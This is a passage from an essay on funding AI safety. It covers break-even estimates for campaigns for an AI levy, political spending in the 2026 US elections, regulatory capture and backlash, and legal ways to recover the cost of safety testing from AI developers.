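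The model leaves out shareholders because it holds the company's total compute fixed, but in practice a developer with plenty of cash could also buy more chips. A levy that shareholders pay, or that slows a reckless race, would place the cost on people with strong ties to the problem, whereas one that mostly raises prices would place it on users, who have some of the weakest ties.

### What a $10 million campaign has to achieve

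A foundation with $10 million could spend it on safety work or on a campaign for a levy that would raise $1 billion for safety in a single year. If a levied dollar does as much good as a donated one, the campaign breaks even when it raises the chance of the levy by one percentage point, because 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. If the campaign would only raise the chance from 30% to 30.5%, the foundation would do more good by funding the safety work.

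More generally, the campaign breaks even when the increase in the chance of success is

p = C / (R × n × s × e)

C is the cost of the campaign, R is the levy's yearly revenue, n is the number of years the levy lasts, s is the share of the revenue that goes to safety, and e is the good done by a levied dollar compared with a donated one. The figures are invented, and the table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

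| Change | Increase in the chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The levy lasts five years | 0.2% |
| Developers cut 40 cents of safety spending for each donated dollar, but none for a levied dollar | 0.6% |
| Developers cut 40 cents for each levied dollar, but none for a donated dollar | 1.7% |
| A levied dollar does half as much good | 2% |
| A tenth of the revenue goes to safety | 10% |
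| A tenth goes to safety, and each dollar does half as much good | 20% |

The last $100 million of a levy will also do less good than the first. If safety spending is $1 billion a year and returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier comparison with malaria, the campaign needs an increase of 1.4%. If the campaign had a 5% chance of provoking a backlash that cut existing safety spending by $200 million, it would need an increase of 2%.

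A levied dollar may also be worth more than a donated one, because donations can leave a developer with more to spend on stronger models, whereas a levy takes money away from it. Taking that money is an extra benefit if the developer is reckless.

Nobody can estimate a campaign's effect to within one percentage point, though, and a donor who assumes that any serious campaign has an effect of at least one point can justify almost any campaign by imagining a large enough levy. Donors can more easily judge which kind of law to back. There is a good case for funding a campaign for a law that commits its revenue to safety, even if the campaign is unlikely to succeed. A campaign for a general tax on AI needs ten times the effect, unless the donor also values the other things the revenue would buy.

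### What political money bought in 2026

The 2026 American elections offer some evidence of what donors can achieve in politics. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $44.4 million spent by super PACs that favour AI safety or oppose the industry's influence, and $27.9 million by pro-industry ones. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, gives a different count, of $48 million spent by safety groups and individual donors by mid-October.

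Much of this money came from a developer, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. The network supports stronger safeguards and backs candidates from both parties. Companies seldom pay for policy work that restricts them, but this gift is a large exception.

The industry's network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election. Most of the Democrats Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, saw every candidate they opposed in the general election lose. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the money's effect from that of the Democratic wave. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also think it unclear how strongly AI affected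 the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, but more voters named issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

The most expensive contest shows that money alone can achieve little. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the industry gained little from Bores's defeat.

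Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, think the industry failed mainly because voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation. If so, the safety donors' money may have changed less than their results suggest, but it may still have mattered in less visible ways. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates from both parties, told Curi he wanted politicians to be able to speak about AI without fearing a rich opponent.

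Some people argue that donors should now move money from research to advocacy. Research grants may partly replace what developers would have spent, whereas a law can raise the safety standard that every developer has to meet. Voters are also paying attention to AI, and their attention may not last. Even the $44.4 million is less than 5% of the roughly $1 billion that safety nonprofits are thought to use in a year, so donors could double it without harming research much.

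Shifting all donations from research to political work would be a mistake, because the laws themselves depend on research. Weil points out that courts can't set punitive damages for a near miss without a way to estimate how bad the accident could have been, and insurers need similar estimates to set premiums. Developers have little reason to fund methods that would raise their own damages and premiums. Many donors also can't fund elections, because American law bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates. It tightly restricts their lobbying too, but they can pay for policy research and some lawsuits.

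### Slow laws, capture and backlash

California shows how slow and uncertain this route can be. The governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, and a narrower one became law a year later. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened that law, which lost its liability provisions before it passed. Friedman adds that rules can be out of date by the time they take effect. For example, a law that covers only models above a certain size will miss a smaller model that is just as dangerous.

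Companies may act before a law passes if they expect one, and a court can extend liability without waiting for a legislature. Still, a donor who thinks the greatest danger will come within two years should put more weight on tests that can start now, because a levy will do very little good if it comes after the dangerous model.

*Capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, is harder to guard against. AI developers, including Anthropic, and a few rich individuals gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Rules that Anthropic pays to promote may be good, but they may also suit Anthropic better than its rivals. Donors without ties to the industry can reduce this problem by paying for some of the drafting and campaigning.

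A levy could create a subtler kind of capture. A safety agency funded by a percentage of AI revenue has more to spend when the industry grows, and a public fund that owns half of every AI company loses money when the government slows those companies down. A fixed yearly charge would avoid some of this conflict.

Political spending can also turn people against the donors. Curi reports that allies of President Trump have attacked Anthropic and the safety advocates close to it. Some Democrats complain that Guardrails Alliance, by opposing some of their colleagues, could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. Leading the Future also lost support when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. If safety becomes one party's cause, a law may pass quickly and disappear when the other party wins. Donors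 therefore have a reason to support sympathetic politicians in both parties, even though most of the Republicans Public First backed lost this time.

### Sending developers the bill later

Miller and Stemplowska think that those who do a defaulter's work can sometimes claim compensation from the defaulter. So if a foundation spends $100 million on tests that developers should have paid for, it seems to have a good moral claim to be repaid.

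A donor who sued a developer to recover the cost of safety work would probably lose. American law generally doesn't let people charge for benefits that nobody asked for. Someone who paints a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away, for example, can't charge for the work. The *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, an influential summary of American case law, describes an exception for a person who performs somebody else's duty to the public when health or safety urgently requires it. German law has a similar rule, under which a person may recover the cost even if the party who neglected the duty objects.

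Both rules apply only if the other party had a legal duty. A moral duty to fund safety isn't enough. American law doesn't generally require AI developers to fund research or pay for outside tests, so a foundation that pays for either isn't performing a developer's legal duty. It also can't normally turn a gift into a loan after making it.

Environmental law is more generous, but it has no equivalent for AI. Under the federal Superfund law of 1980, a private party that pays to clean up hazardous waste can sue the companies responsible for it if the costs were necessary and the work followed federal standards. In 2007, the Supreme Court confirmed that even a company that shares responsibility for the pollution can sue if it cleans up voluntarily.

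Governments have a similar problem. After railway tank cars carrying gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona, the city evacuated people and sued the railway for the cost. A federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that the city couldn't recover it, because the cost of public emergency services normally falls on taxpayers unless a law provides otherwise. Frazier's superfund would be such a law.

Legislators could create a right of recovery for AI testing. If a developer skipped a test that the law required, an approved tester could run it after a warning period and bill the developer at a price fixed in advance. Without the fixed price and the list of required tests, a foundation could make companies pay for any test it thought wise. This right would reduce crowding out, because a developer that left the test to donors would have to pay for it anyway. But it would work only if the law also made developers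 give testers access to their models.

Until then, donors can use contracts. A foundation could offer to pay for a test now if the developer agrees in writing to refund the cost within two years. A developer that is short of cash but wants the test might well agree. If a rich developer refuses, donors at least learn that it doesn't intend to pay, which helps them decide whether to pay for the next test.
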